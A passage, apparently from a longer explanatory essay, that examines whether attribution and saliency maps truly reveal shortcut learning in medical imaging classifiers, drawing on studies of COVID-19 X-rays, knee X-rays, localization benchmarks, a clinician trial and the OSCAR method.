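Clark and colleagues' unsigned figures allow a rough version of the third step. For integrated gradients on cat pictures, the difference is 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09, and for LRP-αβ it is 0.31. The maps reflect a little of what the networks learned, but most of the mark's importance in them comes from something else. The choice of comparison model is crucial, because with networks that had never seen the mark, the difference for integrated gradients would be 0.78 − 1.27 = −0.49, which would suggest that learning the shortcut had made the mark less important.

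Achara and colleagues use a related control. For each image, they compute three maps: one from the model under test, one from a reference model trained on roughly balanced data, and one from a proxy detector, a model trained to recognise the proxy. They rank the regions of each map by importance, then calculate the partial correlation between the tested model's ranking and the proxy detector's, controlling for the reference model's. Regions that would rank high for any model should also rank high in the reference map, so the adjustment removes much of their influence. Any remaining correlation suggests that the tested model uses the same regions as the proxy detector.

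These comparisons require a suspected proxy and enough data to train another model. A hospital that bought a finished model may have neither the training data nor access to the gradients, but it can still do the fifth step by editing images and observing the predictions.

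## Attribution maps in medicine

In medicine, an attribution map, also called a saliency map, is usually a coloured heatmap laid over a scan. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) cites studies from 2017 to 2019 as examples of researchers using these maps to justify a model's predictions and to show where the disease was. The maps are appealing because an image classifier gives a diagnosis without reasons, and a bright patch over the diseased lung seems to explain it.

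An attribution map divides a model's score among parts of an image, but each part has many properties. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of the lungs. Fluid in the lungs makes them 10 units brighter, and so does the exposure setting of the portable scanner. A sick patient on the fixed scanner and a healthy patient on the portable one have equally bright lungs, so the model gives both the same score, and integrated gradients assign all of it to the lungs. Both maps are correct, but they don't show whether the model responded to fluid or to the scanner.

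The glaucoma networks that responded to optic disc size are a real example, since a map highlighting the disc is consistent with both that shortcut and a proper diagnosis. A proxy can also affect the whole image. A 2023 study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for such proxies in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, an early public collection, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, which medical professionals had curated, showed no such differences. A network trained on COVIDx could therefore classify images by the sharpness of the lungs, and its map might still highlight the lungs.

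### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a deliberately absurd experiment in which they trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people abstained from beer or refried beans. They had more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

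A knee X-ray doesn't directly show whether someone eats beans, but the researchers don't attribute the results to chance. Drinking habits vary with sex and age, which both affect how a knee looks. Diet varies by region, and a network can recognise which clinic an X-ray came from. A baseline given only sex, age, weight and clinic would show how much of the 0.73 these factors explain.

The researchers tried to remove differences between sites and between X-ray machine manufacturers. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks learned other patterns instead. Networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers point out that this shows only that a network can learn to detect the year, not that it uses the year when predicting something else.

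The bean predictions came with attribution maps, which Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls spurious. The maps may still have described the networks correctly. If a network estimates someone's sex from bone width, a correct map will highlight the knee. Nobody is likely to wrongly conclude from this that eating beans changes the knee, but if the target had been future joint pain, readers could have mistaken the same map for a discovery.

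### Text markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Attribution maps were more useful in a 2021 study of COVID-19 detectors, because the researchers checked them in other ways. Researchers had built thousands of AI systems to recognise the disease on chest images. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington wanted to know what such systems detect. Teams usually published instructions for building their models, not the trained models themselves, so the three built a network typical of dozens of studies and then hundreds of variants. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes four kinds of test:

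1. They ran the networks on X-rays from new sources, and performance fell.
2. They computed attribution maps. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.
3. They used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images usually fooled the detectors.
4. They swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray, which showed that the detectors' performance depended on it.

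The drop on new data suggested a shortcut but could not identify it. The maps suggested what it might be, but a map can highlight a mark that a network has never learned to use, as the watermark experiments showed. The generated images confirmed that the detectors responded to whatever the generator changed, but a generator can change many things at once, including signs of disease. Swapping the text changed one thing that the researchers chose, so it is the best evidence that the detectors used the text.

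If the team had relied on attribution maps alone, their conclusion would have depended on which maps they examined. The maps that highlighted the lungs would have made the detectors seem sound.

The four tests support the conclusion that the models relied heavily on something other than the disease. They don't support the stronger claim, made by the university's Allen School (2021), that the models ignored clinically significant signs in favour of features such as text markers and the patient's position. To show that the models ignored the disease, the team would have needed to find that the models did no better than chance wherever the proxies were useless.

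DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, so that recognising the hospital doesn't reveal the diagnosis. In their experiments, changing the network's architecture made little difference, but changing the data made a large one.

### Do maps find what radiologists mark?

If a model detects pneumonia by its appearance, a correct map should highlight the area that a radiologist would mark. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested whether eight kinds of map do this. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), with 246 positive test images, and one for pneumonia, with 601.

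They treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel was inside the marked area. *Precision* is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the marked area, and *recall* is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both across all score thresholds for counting a pixel as highlighted, and a perfect map scores 1.

| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
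|---|---|---|
| Best map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst map method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the areas marked in other images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row works like a proxy-only baseline. It gives the same answer for every patient, without using the patient's X-ray or the classifier. Only XRAI, which scores whole segments of an image, clearly beat it. Of the other seven methods, three did about as well as the baseline for pneumothorax and four did worse. For pneumonia, all seven did worse.

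Arun and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. On the pneumonia images, smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better with random weights than with trained ones, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. XRAI located disease better with trained weights on both collections, so its maps reflect something the classifier learned. But its maps before and after randomisation were still more alike than maps of two different patients usually are, so much of what XRAI shows seems to come from the X-ray itself.

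A localization score depends on both the map and the classifier, so low scores in the table don't prove that the maps are wrong about the classifier. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube, a correct map will highlight the tube and score badly. A high score doesn't prove that the classifier uses the disease either, because the classifier may use another property of the same place. To test the map alone, researchers need a classifier whose evidence they already know, for instance because they planted a mark in its training data.

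Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained to do so. This is good advice, but such a network doesn't explain a separate classifier's diagnosis. A doctor who saw the network's accurate outline beside the classifier's prediction might easily assume that the outline explained it.

Maps can also differ between two classifiers trained in the same way from different random starts. On the pneumothorax images, the similarity between their maps (where 1 means identical) was 0.18 with SmoothGrad and 0.64 with XRAI, the most consistent method. Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung produced outlines with a similarity of 0.98. The two classifiers may have learned to use different features, which could explain part of the difference between their maps.

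A 2023 study of glaucoma, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, found that how well saliency maps agree with medical criteria can depend on where the images come from. On images from the researchers' own dataset, most maps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as doctors would expect. On images from other sources, this agreement disappeared, even where the model's accuracy fell only slightly. A hospital therefore can't assume that maps published with a model show how it will work on the hospital's own patients.

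More recent work has also found poor localization. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, published in July 2025, a blinded radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from three datasets, all produced from a 3D version of ResNet, a standard image network. Only 37 maps highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately highlighted the lesion's core. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, so low resolution may explain some of these failures.

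The study's own model is a transformer built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on large numbers of unlabelled images. The study presents this model's maps as much more informative than the ResNet's. But the comparison changes both the model and the kind of map. The transformer's maps show attention, which is how strongly the network weights each part of the scan when it combines information. A part can receive a lot of attention without having much effect on the diagnosis.

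### Clinicians and a biased model

A map could still be useful if it helped doctors notice when a model was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

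Each clinician first saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see image-based explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
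|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, with explanation | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, with explanation | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians doing worse than with no AI.

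According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that the model was responding to age and then distrust its diagnosis. People who judged a dog-breed classifier in the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had similar trouble when nobody had warned them about shortcuts.

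The participants in this experiment were not radiologists, and specialists may read maps better. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, describes a comparable result with 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding maps was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeon study measured whether maps improve diagnosis in general, so it doesn't show whether neurosurgeons would notice a biased model.

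The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better than two kinds of attribution map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Counterfactual images can also show which property affects the model's answer, as well as where it is in the image.

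### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

Researchers can compare the attribution maps of several models statistically instead of asking people to interpret maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called OSCAR. Like the related control in the previous section, OSCAR compares the tested model's maps with those of a proxy detector and of a reference model trained on balanced data. It divides every test image into the same regions, such as squares or parts of the brain, and ranks the regions within each image by their average attribution score. To get one result for the whole dataset, it then takes each region's median rank over all the images and calculates the partial correlation from these medians.

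Suppose the tested model's ranking correlates at 0.6 with the proxy detector's, and both correlate at 0.7 with the reference model's. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so a balanced model shares most of the apparent agreement.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. In the X-ray experiment, the target was effusion and the proxy was the patient's sex. They trained the tested networks on 5,000 images with effusion, 4,975 of them from women, and 5,000 images without it, 4,975 of them from men. The partial correlations for the X-rays were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. For the faces, where the target was blond hair and the proxy was gender, the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97. For the brain scans, the correlation was 0.89.

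These are extreme cases, because a network that learned only to recognise sex would have been right on 99.5% of the training X-rays. The team therefore weakened the link in stages, until 60% of the effusion images came from women. The partial correlation on the X-rays fell towards zero, but a probe could still predict the patient's sex from a network's activations about as well as before. For one type of network, the probe's AUC was 0.92 with the strongest link and 0.91 with balanced data. OSCAR therefore comes closer than a probe to measuring a network's use of the proxy.

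On the faces, the partial correlation fell below zero as the link weakened. Achara and colleagues suggest that this happens when the proxy's features are concentrated in a few places. If a weak shortcut gives a negative value and a strong one a positive value, some shortcut in between will give zero, so a result near zero doesn't show that the model has no shortcut.

The p-values may also be too low. The team calculated them by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats the regions as independent. But with images of this size, Grad-CAM on ResNet50 enlarges a grid of only 49 cells, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores. Two unrelated rankings can therefore agree by chance more often than shuffled ones do.

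In the most demanding check, the team used OSCAR's maps to intervene inside the trained networks, weakening the regions associated with the proxy and strengthening those associated with the task. For comparison, they applied ten versions of each map with the values moved to the wrong places. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of target and proxy.

| Network and images | Unchanged | With OSCAR's map | With misplaced maps, average |
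|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is good evidence that the map had identified regions that mattered. The X-ray results are much weaker evidence, because one network improved slightly, the other got slightly worse, and both changes were within the range of variation among the misplaced maps. Achara and colleagues point out that effusion doesn't always appear in the same place. Traces of a patient's sex may also be spread across the whole chest, in which case no map of regions could separate them from signs of disease.

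OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another. It can't find a shortcut that the model uses only in a small subgroup, because it combines all the images into one ranking.

### Three errors

Three different things can go wrong when someone uses a map as evidence, and each has its own remedy.

An attribution map can misdescribe the model, and a doctor can't detect this just by looking at the map, because a wrong map may look more convincing than an accurate one. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its maps had hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights in the 2018 test. Detecting this error requires changing the model or the input and checking whether the map and the predictions change as they should.

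**A reader can infer too much from an accurate map.** In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important for COVID-19, yet tests revealed bias in the data. When Sourget and colleagues examined a network's predictions of an enlarged heart, SHAP highlighted both the heart and, in patients who had one, the pacemaker. A reader who saw only the highlighted heart might conclude that the network had no shortcut. To correct this error, researchers have to vary one property, such as the size of the heart or the presence of the pacemaker, while keeping the rest of the image the same, since a better map wouldn't correct it.

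**People can use the map to reassure.** They then treat it as a sign of quality without having decided what result would count against the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, says AI systems have excellent interpretability because they highlight critical lesion regions, and concludes that this gives clinicians reliable support. In a survey included in the 2026 systematic review, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM explanations high ratings for trust, but the survey did not test whether that trust was justified.

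The remedy is to decide in advance which maps would count against the model, and then to report a random sample of the maps or a score for the whole test set. Researchers can also limit what they claim, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with a tuberculosis model in *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024). The team examined a small selection of heatmaps for both correct and false alarms, and described this step as primarily exploratory because nobody had marked where the disease was on the X-rays.
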